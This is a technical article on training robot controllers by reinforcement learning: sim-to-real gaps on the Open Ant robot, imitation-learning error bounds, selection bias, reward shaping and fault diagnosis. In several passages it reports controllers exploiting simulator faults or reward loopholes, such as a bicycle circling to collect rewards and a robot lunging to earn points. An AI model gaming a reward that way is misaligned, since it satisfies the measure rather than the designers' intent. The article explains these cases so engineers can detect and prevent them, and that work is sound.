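Many researchers test new learning algorithms on the Ant, a simulated creature with a round body and four legs. It would be hard to build as specified, because it stands about 75 cm tall and weighs only 0.9 kg. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) therefore built a smaller and relatively heavier version with eight motors, along with a simulator that matches it. The parts cost about $2,200.

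The robot had to walk back and forth across a circle with a radius of 30 cm. Its reward at each step was the distance it had moved in the required direction, as measured by an overhead camera. The required direction reversed whenever the robot left the circle on the far side, so nobody had to carry it back to the start. The reward needed no bonus for staying upright.

In early experiments, some controllers earned high rewards in the simulator by moving the legs in rapid jerks, which made the simulated robot slide forwards but not the real one. To find the fault, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the robot moved along the floor. They then adjusted the softness and damping of the contact between foot and floor until the simulated robot stopped sliding.

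The researchers also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, with a time constant of 0.12 seconds, because the motors had been reacting too sharply to small errors. In the simplest kind of lag, a motor with this time constant completes about 63% of a movement in the first 0.12 seconds. A leg swing that takes two seconds to go back and forth keeps about 94% of its size, but if the command reverses every 0.12 seconds, the leg makes only about 30% of the movement. The more realistic motor therefore makes jittering much less rewarding and barely changes ordinary steps.

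Delay is easy to overlook because a simulator can pause while the controller chooses an action, but a robot keeps moving. Lupu and colleagues found that the cheaper motors on another version of the robot responded one time step late, a delay their simulator did not yet include. Learning on the real robot could also vary with the computer that ran the program.

Lupu and colleagues used the improved simulator, without randomizing its physics, to train 2,304 controllers with Soft Actor-Critic, a common neural-network algorithm. Each controller trained for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They chose ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without intervening.

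All ten controllers made the robot walk in the right direction. This is a good result for a simulator that the researchers calibrated partly by pressing a leg against a kitchen scale and tilting the robot on a plate to measure friction. But the controllers ranked differently by speed than they had in simulation, and the fastest in simulation was only sixth on the robot.

Choosing among ten controllers at random would, on average, work about as well as that. The simulator's scores had some value, because the slower controllers tended to get tangled in the robot's cable more often. Each controller also had only one ten-minute run, so the cable or luck may explain part of the change in order. An engineer who trains thousands of controllers and keeps the one with the highest simulated score still can't assume it will perform best on the robot. Testing all 2,304 would take 16 days of continuous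 walking, but testing ten took less than two hours.

At a winter school in Malaysia, five teams with little experience of robotics had three days with the robot, and all of them also got a simulation-trained controller to work on it. The robot only had to walk forwards.

Lupu and colleagues also trained the robot without a simulator, in five 80-minute trials with each of two very different algorithms. The robot learned to walk in every trial with both Soft Actor-Critic and Sarsa, the simpler algorithm that Vamplew had used on Lego robots, although with Sarsa it reached only 2 to 4 cm per second. Mahmood and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a single algorithm could learn on several physical robots, and the Open Ant results add evidence that learning on physical robots can be repeatable. The results can't show whether training in simulation or on the robot is better, because the researchers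 used different settings for the two.

The simulator was still useful for this training. Lupu and colleagues used it to compare 100 combinations of settings for Sarsa, with ten runs each, before using the physical robot. It also reproduced a failure they couldn't explain. Occasionally, a robot that had been walking well suddenly received almost no reward, then later recovered. Because this happened in simulation as well as on the physical robot, a hardware fault is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

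Training on the robot rules out jittering that works only in a simulator, but also wears it out. Lupu and colleagues cut the initial period of random movements from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly to avoid damage. One leg broke during the trials, and they repaired it within ten minutes. During earlier training the robot had worn holes in its feet, so they gave it rubbery socks. Its walking also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, and the dust gradually changed the friction they had measured for the simulator.

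## Mathematical explanations of the failures

Some of these failures follow from fairly simple mathematics. Researchers have proved how mistakes can build up when a controller copies a person, why the controller with the best simulated score tends to do worse on the robot than in simulation, and when an extra reward changes what a program learns. The proofs need assumptions that real robots only partly meet, so they explain some cases much better than others.

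### How copying errors add up

Suppose a controller learns to steer by copying a person, and steers differently from the person in 1% of the situations in the demonstrations. On drives of 100 steps, it may average more than one mistake per drive, because a mistake can take the car to a part of the road where the person never drove, and the 1% figure doesn't apply there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps and e the controller's average error rate along the person's route. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. Then

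cost of the controller ≤ cost of the person + T²e.

To see why, let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the chance of a mistake at each step of the person's route. Their average is e, so they add up to Te, and the chance that the controller has left the route by any given step is at most Te. A step off the route costs at most 1 more than a step on it, so over T steps the extra cost is at most T × Te, or T²e.

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 100, which is every step of the drive. A controller can do this badly if it always takes a wrong turn at the first step but would have steered perfectly along the rest of the person's route. Its average error on that route is only 1%, but it spends all 100 steps in the wrong place.

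If the controller instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step and never returns to the route after one, the chance that it is still on the route after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. The table gives the average number of steps that go wrong.

| Length of the drive | Controller never recovers | Controller recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 1 |

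If the controller can't recover from a mistake, lengthening a drive from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the expected number of bad steps. The growth slows on longer drives because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) includes another example, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own prediction. The paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same e and T, fewer than 37 because a second mistake can cancel the first.

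The bound describes the worst case, and many controllers that copy a person do much better. It explains why ALVINN needed artificial examples of how to return to its lane. It doesn't predict how often a given vehicle will fail, which depends on whether the vehicle tends to drift back into its lane by itself. It also measures error only against the person's driving, so a controller that copies a bad driver perfectly has an error rate of zero.

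### Collecting corrections on the controller's own path

Ross and colleagues developed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that collects corrections for the mistakes a controller actually makes, so nobody has to guess them in advance, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN. The method first trains a controller on ordinary demonstrations. This controller then drives, and a person supplies the correct command for every situation it gets into. The program adds these situations and commands to the earlier data, trains a new controller on everything, and repeats the process. It finally keeps the controller that does best in a test.

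The advantage of this method comes from measuring the error rate e on the route that the controller itself takes. Suppose also that a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. Then

cost of the controller ≤ cost of the person + uTe.

The proof compares a series of imaginary drives. In the first, the person drives all T steps. In the second, the controller drives the first step and the person drives the rest. Each later drive gives the controller one more step, until it drives all T. On average, the controller and the person disagree at the newly added step with probability e, and a disagreement adds at most u to the loss, so the T changes together add at most uTe.

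With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most u. If the person could undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the controller's mistakes would add at most 5 on average, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. But if one mistake can wreck the machine, u is also about 100 and the new bound is no better than the old one. DAgger is therefore much better suited to a car drifting towards the edge of its lane than to a helicopter close to the ground.

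The controller still has to reach a low error rate on its own route, which changes whenever the controller does. Ross and colleagues require a "no-regret" training method, which produces a new controller each round. Averaged over many rounds, these controllers do almost as well on their own routes as the best single controller would have done on all of those routes together. If some controller could agree with the person in 99% of all the recorded situations, the average error of the trained controllers approaches 1%. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so its error rate on its own route is about 1% or less.

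This argument assumes that the controller can copy the person on all those routes and that the person can supply the right answers. The proof also assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped training objective, which simple linear controllers can have but deep neural networks generally don't. If each round provides unlimited data, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. With limited data, the basic proof requires a number of recorded drives that grows with the square of uT, although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to reduce this.

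In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds. In tests on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller used small images from the game to steer a kart around a track floating in space. A controller trained only on a person's laps kept driving the kart off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixed several controllers at random, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

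In the game Super Mario Bros., the demonstrations came from a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to copy them sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck. With DAgger it learned to get out, and it covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long. Ross and colleagues also tried the method on handwriting, where the program uses its guess for one letter to help read the next. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The small gain fits the theory, because an early mistake changes only a small part of the program's next input.

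None of these tests involved a physical robot. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, but the controller's early attempts could have wrecked a real car. Ross and colleagues let the person give some of the commands in the first rounds, which should help, but their proof is about the penalties for mistakes and doesn't guarantee that any particular round is safe.

### Why the best score is usually too high

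Simulators score every controller somewhat inaccurately, some too high and others too low. A program that picks the controller with the highest score therefore tends to pick one whose score is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and a 2019 robotics paper, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "simulation optimization bias".

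The proof takes only a few lines. Assume that the simulator's errors average out to zero for each controller, and call the controller that is truly best B. The winner's simulated score is at least as high as B's simulated score, or it wouldn't have won. On average, B's simulated score equals its true score. So the winner's simulated score is, on average, at least as high as the best true score, which no controller can exceed on the robot. In symbols, with J_i for the true score of controller i and Ĵ_i for its simulated score,

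E[max Ĵ_i] ≥ max J_i.

The simulator can therefore be fair to every controller and still give a misleading score for the one that the program selects.

Suppose the true scores of many controllers follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds an independent error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 10. The program keeps the controller with the highest simulated score.

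| Controllers compared | Winner's average score in simulation | Winner's average score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 |

Searching harder still raises the score on the robot in this example, but it also widens the gap between the expected and actual scores from 11 points to 23. An engineer who expected 96 would get 73. The gap also depends on how much the controllers really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* that fixed an error in their simulation, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

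A bell curve, however, understates a simulator's largest errors. Suppose that one controller in a thousand is useless on the robot but gains 100 points in simulation by exploiting a fault. A search through 10 controllers has a 1% chance of including such a controller, and a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance. If one is included, it will almost certainly get the highest score, so a larger search makes the result on the robot worse. The Khepera controller that always turned exactly 90 degrees seems closer to this case than to the one in the table.

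Averaging each controller's score over several models, as Bagnell and Schneider did for their helicopter, reduces the gap between simulated and real scores if the models are wrong in different ways. With 25 models whose errors are independent, the error in each controller's score falls from 10 to 2. The best of 100 controllers then scores about 76 in simulation and 75 on the robot.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives a more formal guarantee for training in many simulators. If the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly enough, the ideal controller for the whole set loses relatively little on the real system, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The theorem assumes that training finds this ideal controller, so it does not cover choosing among controllers by their scores in a limited number of simulations.

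The selection argument explains why the controller a program selects should do worse on hardware than its simulated score, but it doesn't explain errors that come from an inaccurate simulator. In the paddling experiments, the simulations underestimated performance, which selection alone would not cause.

### Alternating between fitting and flying

The simulator errors discussed so far have been random. The errors of a model fitted to recordings are easier to predict, because the model tends to be accurate where there are many recordings and inaccurate where there are few. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyses what happens when a program fits a model once, calculates the best controller for that model and then runs the controller on the machine.

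They use costs, so lower is better. Let d be the model's average error on the recordings, measured by how far the predicted chances of each next state differ from the true ones. Let c₁ be the largest ratio between how often the chosen controller takes some action in some state and how often that combination occurs in the recordings. If it never occurs in the recordings but the controller uses it, the ratio is infinite. Let c₂ be the same ratio for any rival controller. The argument then has three steps:

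1. The chosen controller's real cost is at most ½Hc₁d higher than its cost in the model.
2. In the model, the chosen controller costs no more than the rival, because the program chose it.
3. The rival's cost in the model is at most ½Hc₂d higher than its real cost.

Adding these together gives

real cost of the chosen controller ≤ real cost of the rival + ½(c₁ + c₂)Hd.

H = γR/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the model can be wrong at every step, and the other because each error can affect all the steps after it. Step 2 assumes a perfect search. If the search is imperfect, its shortfall adds to the total.

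The ratio c₂ can't be avoided, since a program can't learn to match a controller that operates where nobody has collected data. The ratio c₁ is the harmful one, because the model may badly underestimate the cost where data is scarce, and the search then tends to choose controllers that send the machine there.

Suppose a pilot spends 1% of a recorded flight in steep tilts, and the model has an error of 0.1 in those tilts but is accurate everywhere else. Its average error on the recording is only 0.001. If steep tilts score well in the model, the controller that scores best in the model may spend half its time in them. The model's average error during that controller's flight would then be 0.05, fifty times its error on the recording.

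Berkeley's penalty of 50,000 points for leaving the recorded states helped keep c₁ small. Ross and Bagnell remove c₁ from the bound by changing how the program collects data. In each round, half of the new data comes from flying the latest controller and half from a fixed source, such as an expert pilot. The program refits the model to all the data so far, calculates a new controller and repeats. If the model is inaccurate at steep tilts and the controller often flies at them, the next round contains many recordings of them.

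Their guarantee covers the best controller of the series, or one picked from it at random:

real cost ≤ real cost of the rival + c₂H(d* + r).

The first term in the brackets, d*, is the error of the best available model on the data from all the rounds. The second, r, shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue if the method for updating the model is no-regret, as in DAgger. The search's shortfall again adds to the total.

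The formula doesn't require any of the available models to be correct. Earlier guarantees assumed that the true system was among the models, but no simple model describes a helicopter exactly. Under the new result, either the program finds a good controller, or no available model fits all the collected data well, in which case the engineer needs a different kind of model. A program that fits its model only once can produce a terrible controller even when the model's error is low.

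The bounds are too loose to predict actual costs. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900, while the total cost of any controller is at most 100. In the pilot example, with c₁ = 50, c₂ = 1 and d = 0.001, the first bound allows an extra cost of about 252, which is more than any controller's total cost can be. The second allows about 10 once r is negligible, but only if some model still has an error of 0.001 after all the flights in steep tilts are added to the data.

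Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables, using linear models. In one test, the helicopter had to hover with a one-step delay in its controls, which these models couldn't represent. They compared three sources of data: small random changes around the desired flight, an expert controller, and the expert with random changes to its commands. When the program fitted its model only once to data from one source, the helicopter hovered well with just one of the three. With repeated rounds, it eventually hovered well with all of them.

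The procedure of Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's flights only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. As the controller's own flights pile up, they can outweigh the expert's, and the program may end up with a model that is accurate only for mediocre flying. Using equal amounts of data from the two sources prevents this. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) raises a related concern, that a controller which barely moves the robot may provide too little information to correct the simulator. Its method adjusts a set of simulators using only scores measured on the real robot.

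The Stanford helicopters fit this theory fairly well. Their original model left out the moving air, so refitting could not have made it accurate during aerobatics, and d* stayed large until the researchers switched to a different kind of model.

The theorem also assumes that the machine doesn't change, but the walking robot Leo's motors heated up and its gears broke. The program must also fly each new controller to find out where the model is wrong. Those flights are risky because the theorem limits how badly the best controller can perform, but not the ones before it.

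### Which bonuses are safe

Even with a perfect model, a robot can learn the wrong behavior if an added reward encourages it. The standard example is Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first stage of the work, in which the program only had to keep the bicycle upright. At each step it could turn the handlebars and lean a little to the side. It fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

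When the bicycle also had to reach a goal, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), explained that they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away.

If the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 m earns 60 points a lap, because half of each lap brings it 60 m closer. It can repeat this for as long as it stays upright.

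Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted bonuses over the first three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

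[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. All controllers therefore gain or lose the same amount from a given start, so their ranking doesn't change.

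For tasks without discounting (γ = 1), the proof requires an end state that the robot is certain to reach and that has a potential of zero. Without this condition, two attempts that end in different places could receive different totals.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a small undiscounted example. A bicycle has to move forward three times and then take a last step to the goal. Each move forward or back loses 1 point, and the last step earns 100. The first bonus in the table adds 3 points for every move forward, and the second also subtracts 3 points for every move back.

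| Route | No bonus | Bonus for forward moves only | Bonus based on a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the first bonus, the program can earn more than 106 by going back and forth before it finishes, and the longer it does this, the more it earns. With the second, going back and forth costs the same as it did without any bonus. (The potential in this example is 9 at the goal instead of zero, which adds the same 9 points to every completed trip and changes nothing else.)

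The discount factor in the formula is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer gives +3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back. The penalty comes one step later, so it counts for only 2.97, and each round trip earns 0.03 points more than it should. With the correct formula, the two rewards cancel exactly.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the theorem with potentials in physics. A walker who returns to the starting point by any path has climbed as far as they have descended. Similarly, a bonus that behaves like a change in height gives no net reward for a loop. The original bicycle bonus did, because it rewarded movement toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it.

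According to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already obtained the 1999 paper's result in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Roughly, if a designer knows nothing about how the machine responds, only potential-based bonuses are certain to be safe. If the designer does know how it responds, other changes may be harmless too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best behaviour in a particular task.

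### When the theorem doesn't help

The theorem compares finished controllers and doesn't cover how quickly a program finds a good one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for programs that estimate the values of actions, a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates. The bonus is in effect a first guess about which states are good, so a sensible bonus can save a lot of exploration, though a bad one can lead to wasted exploration.

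The bonus may have no effect on a policy search that compares only the total scores of complete attempts. If all attempts start in the same state and the final potential is zero, they all receive the same extra amount. In ball-in-a-cup, attempts in which the ball tapped the underside of the cup would still have outscored the near misses by the same margin. Kober and Peters needed a reward that changed the order of the attempts, which the theorem rules out for potential-based bonuses.

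The theorem also means that adding a potential cannot correct a reward that favours bad behaviour. When the penalty for falling was too small, Leo could earn 20 points by lunging forward and falling over, and nothing by standing still. Suppose the designer adds a potential of −50 for the starting position and zero for the end of the attempt. Both behaviours then gain 50 points, so lunging earns 70 and standing still earns 50. Any other potential would also leave lunging 20 points ahead. To make standing still the better choice, the designer has to change the original reward, for example by increasing the penalty for falling.

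The mistake was also in the reward for success when a broken toe sensor gave Leo's leg the full reward for the wrong movement, and when Robometer gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues' repair changed which attempts earned the most reward.

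## Tests for finding the cause of a failure

When a learned controller makes a helicopter wobble, the cause may be an inaccurate simulator, a search that stopped too soon or a cost function that doesn't penalise wobbling. The flight can look much the same in all three cases, but each cause needs a different fix. Andrew Ng taught his Stanford students a short procedure for telling these causes apart, and his group used it routinely.

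### Ng's three tests

Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts with a controller that flies much worse than the human pilot. The engineers have built a simulator, chosen a cost function and run a program that searches for the controller with the lowest cost in simulation. If the simulator is accurate, the program really minimises the cost, and a low cost really means good flying, then the controller should fly well. It doesn't, so at least one of these three assumptions is false. Writing J(human) for the pilot's cost and J(RL) for the learned controller's, Ng looks for the false one as follows:

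1. If the controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the problem is in the simulator.
2. Otherwise, if J(human) < J(RL), the problem is in the learning algorithm. The pilot has found a cheaper way to fly, and the program has missed it.
3. If J(human) ≥ J(RL), the problem is in the cost function, because the pilot flies better without getting a better score.

In *MachineLearning-Lecture11*, Ng first states the second test backwards and then corrects himself, so the slides are a safer guide than the spoken lecture. In *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, he repeats the procedure with rewards instead of costs, which reverses the inequalities.

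In an invented example, a helicopter has to hover in one place and is scored on its average squared distance from that place, in square metres. The pilot hovers smoothly and scores 0.5.

| Learned controller in simulation | Same controller on the helicopter | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers smoothly, cost 0.2 | Swings widely, cost 9 | Simulator |
| Drifts away, cost 6 | Drifts away, cost 6.5 | Learning algorithm |
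| Jerks constantly, cost 0.2 | Jerks constantly, cost 0.3 | Cost function |

The third controller stays closer to the target than the pilot does, but only by jerking the helicopter about, which this cost function doesn't penalise. Somebody has to watch the simulated flight to notice this. An engineer who looked only at the cost of 0.2 would conclude the controller flew well in simulation and wrongly suspect the simulator.

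A wrong guess about the cause can waste years of work. Ng told the class that someone could spend six years and write a PhD thesis on a better helicopter simulator, and it wouldn't help if the fault lay elsewhere. When a student asked what had ended up being wrong with the helicopter, he said that it changed all the time but was "quite often" the simulator.

He gave no count, but the answer fits the airflow missing from the Stanford model. This answer is also to be expected because engineers usually fly a controller only once it looks good in simulation. If it then fails in flight, the first test can only point to the simulator.

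### What the verdicts leave open

According to Ng, engineers can compare the two costs either on the real helicopter or in simulation. The choice can change the result. Suppose the simulated gusts are so much stronger than real ones that no controller can get below a cost of 2 in the simulator. The program finds a controller that reaches 2, but it overreacts in calmer air and has a cost of 1.5 on the real helicopter. The pilot's cost there is 0.5, so the second test, using the real costs, points to the learning algorithm. The fault is actually in the simulator, since the program found a controller with the lowest possible simulated cost.

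The comparison would be fairer if the pilot also flew in the simulator. Ng's group rarely did this, though it informally asked its pilot to look at the simulator.

The second verdict also covers two faults. The program may have searched badly, or the controller's formula may be too simple to fly as the pilot does. The Berkeley researchers chose by hand which measurements could affect each command, so a pilot could react to things that their controller would ignore however long the program searched.

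A test can correctly identify the cause of a failure and still not show the easiest fix. In ball-in-a-cup, a catch would have scored best even under the first reward, so Ng's second test would have pointed to the learning algorithm, but Kober and Peters solved the problem by changing the reward. The first test would have pointed to the simulator for the Stanford flips that oscillated in flight, but a heavier penalty for changing commands fixed them.

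The procedure finds only one fault at a time. If the search stopped too soon and the simulator is also inaccurate, the controller flies badly in simulation, and the second test identifies the search as the cause. After the engineer improves the search, the controller flies well in simulation, and the simulator's fault appears only in the next real flight. Repeating the tests will eventually reveal both faults, unless a crash destroys the helicopter first.

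In his draft book *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) suggests counting how many errors come from each part of a system. His main example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the scoring formula gives the correct sentence a higher score, the search failed to find it; if the wrong sentence scores higher, the formula is at fault. An engineer repeats this check for each error, and if 95% of the errors come from the formula, improving the search could remove only about 5% of them. A helicopter team could count bad landings in the same way, but each landing would still be assigned only one cause.

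### Comparing with a person

The second and third tests need somebody who flies better than the controller. Ng said his group could use them only because it had "an amazingly good human pilot", and that others might have to invent their own tests.

*Machine Learning Yearning* calls this comparison between a human pilot and the controller the Optimization Verification test, and applies it to landing a helicopter with the engine off. The reward has to balance a smooth ride against landing in the right spot. Ng points out that the pilot's landing needn't be the best possible, only better than the controller's, so a mediocre pilot is good enough to diagnose a very bad controller.

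As a controller improves, fewer people perform well enough to serve as a comparison. Berkeley's learned helicopter controller hovered more steadily than the human pilot, so the pilot's hovering could no longer have exposed a fault in the cost function. The engineers would have had to find any remaining fault by reasoning, as they did when they changed the reward for following a route.

### Checking the model before flight

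Ng's first test requires a flight, which is risky if the simulator is wrong. So before their first flight in Berkeley, Ng and colleagues checked the model against the 140 seconds of recordings they hadn't used to fit it. They started the model from a recorded moment, gave it the pilot's actual commands, and compared its predictions with what the helicopter had done.

One set of plots showed how the average squared error in quantities such as forward speed changed as the model predicted further ahead, up to one second. The researchers used these plots to choose between versions of the model, because a model can predict the next fiftieth of a second well and still drift badly over a full second.

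Ng and colleagues used another plot to check whether the model's predicted range of error was wide enough. It covered ten seconds of flight, with the model reset to the true state every two seconds. They drew error bars of two standard deviations around each prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should fall outside such bars about 5% of the time. They report checking many such plots to see that it "rarely" did, but don't give a percentage.

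They worried that errors at successive steps might be related. Suppose each of the 50 predictions in a second adds a typical error of 1 cm/s to the speed. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error after one second is √50, or about 7 cm/s. If the same error repeats at every step, the total is 50 cm/s. A test of single steps would give the same result in both cases, but if the error repeated, the helicopter's speed would soon fall outside the error bars.

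Recorded moments a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a model can easily predict one from its neighbours. The researchers tuned the regression by leaving out one moment and predicting it from the rest. To keep the prediction from being too easy, they also left out 16 seconds of data around that moment.

Both the fitting data and the test data came from a human pilot, so these checks measure only how well the model predicts that pilot's kind of flying. A learned controller may fly differently, and the model may then be less accurate. The later Stanford model, for example, was accurate in ordinary flight but not in aerobatics.

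*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one controller's scores in the two. The Berkeley plots measured the reality gap, and Ng's first test checks for a performance gap. A large reality gap doesn't always mean a large performance gap, because an inaccurate simulator can still produce a good controller if the controller tolerates the errors.

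### Faults in sensors and timing

In the later lecture, a student suggested that the hardware might be altering the controller's commands before they took effect. Ng agreed that this could happen and said he had seen it on other robots. He thought the first test might be better described as checking whether the simulator matches the hardware, but he couldn't think of a good test for a hardware fault.

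A loose connection and a badly modelled rotor can both make a controller that flies well in simulation fly badly outdoors, but only the rotor error calls for a better simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) treats mismatches in observations, actions and the machine's response separately, and notes that most simulators assume actions take effect instantly, while real mechanical parts add delays. The Berkeley model already included three extra variables for such delays.

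*Physical AI* (2026) warns that if a sensor's clock is slightly off while the robot is moving, engineers can mistake the timing error for a wrongly measured sensor position. For example, if a robot moves at 1 m/s and its camera images arrive 50 milliseconds late, everything appears 5 cm out of place. Driving at half the speed would help to separate the two explanations, because only an error caused by a delay would halve.

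A sensor fault can make the reward look wrong. When the walking robot Leo's toe sensor stuck, a properly placed foot would have scored no better than the leg's useless movement. Ng's third test would therefore indicate a problem with the reward, although the reward had worked well until the sensor broke.

### Tracing a failure to particular moments

Ng's slides also describe error analysis, a way to examine a system with several parts. In an invented face-recognition system with 85% accuracy, an engineer replaces the parts' outputs with correct answers, one after another. Perfect background removal raises accuracy only to 85.1%, but adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, so face detection deserves more work.

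Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, apply a similar idea to individual steps within a single run. Their program takes a recording of a controller performing badly in the real environment. It replaces the real outcome at selected steps with the world model's prediction, continues the run in that model and checks whether the score recovers.

The order of replacement can matter. Suppose two errors together lower a robot's score by 6 points, and correcting either one restores all 6. The program then attributes all 6 points to whichever error it corrects first. Li and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each error's effect over every possible order. In this example, it attributes 3 points to each error.

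Trying every combination of steps would take far too long, so the program divides the recording into halves, discards any half that makes no difference and divides the rest again. In one test, a controller for the video game Pong scored 21 in the ordinary game, which served as the model, and 15 in a version with 15 screen blackouts, which stood in for reality. The program found that only two of the blackouts had caused the lower score. One of them came 64 steps before the opponent scored, so an engineer looking only at the moment of failure would probably have missed it.

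Li and colleagues also tested a neural network that had learned to simulate Pong. They could reproduce the real score by correcting its predictions at an average of 2.7 steps. When they instead corrected the steps with the largest errors in the predicted picture, they needed 6.0. Plots like Berkeley's therefore have another weakness, because an average prediction error doesn't show which errors affect the result.

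The method assumes that the important errors are few and don't cancel each other. It worked less well on a simulated robot arm moving a cube, where correcting less than half of a run repaired only 18 of 45 failures. A constant fault, such as the airflow missing from the Stanford model, would probably be harder still, because it affects almost every moment of a manoeuvre. Li and colleagues tested the method only on games and simulated tasks, not on physical robots.

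### Tracing a failure to a part of the simulator

An engineer who knows when a simulator went wrong still has to find what to change in it. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) look for the faulty part by checking recordings against physical rules that the correct system must obey. For example, a rigid link must keep its length, and a frictionless pendulum with no motor must keep its total energy. If the recordings break one rule and obey the others, the broken rule narrows the search.

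Their program then changes one physical parameter at a time, such as the mass of a link, to see whether a different value explains the recordings. In tests with 15 deliberate faults and no measurement noise, it identified the broken rule every time. Seven of the faults were a wrong value for a single parameter, and the program identified that parameter in all seven. If no single parameter explains the recordings, the program reports this instead of choosing the one that fits best, whereas Ng's procedure always names a possible cause.

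Most of the benefit seems to come from a good list of rules. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave the same measurements to a standard statistical test, it located the faults almost as well. They also found an observation fault in Reacher, a widely used simulated arm, which was reporting an out-of-date position. All of this work was done in simulators, and many of the rules would be harder to check on a physical robot with friction, worn gears and noisy sensors.

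Some researchers still diagnose failures by inspection. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers studied videos, the planner's history and the recorded positions of the robot and objects, then chose one main cause for each failed attempt. On a sample of 30 failures, the majority verdict of three reviewers matched the original label in 27. This agreement is good, but it measures consistency more than correctness. A label such as "failed to grasp" identifies the step that went wrong, but the engineer still has to find out whether the camera, the timing or the controller caused it.

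## Methods for preventing damage, and trials of them

Many tests for diagnosing a failure require a robot that the failure did not break. Engineers protect the robot with simple workshop precautions and with learning methods that limit what it may try. Few of these methods have been tested thoroughly on hardware, and the largest comparison used a simulator.

### Workshop safeguards

A safety pilot can stop a failing controller before the machine hits anything, as on the Stanford helicopters, but every test then needs an expert, who has to notice the problem in time. An emergency stop that cuts the power is cheaper and works well for a wheeled robot, which rolls to a halt, but it would crash a helicopter.

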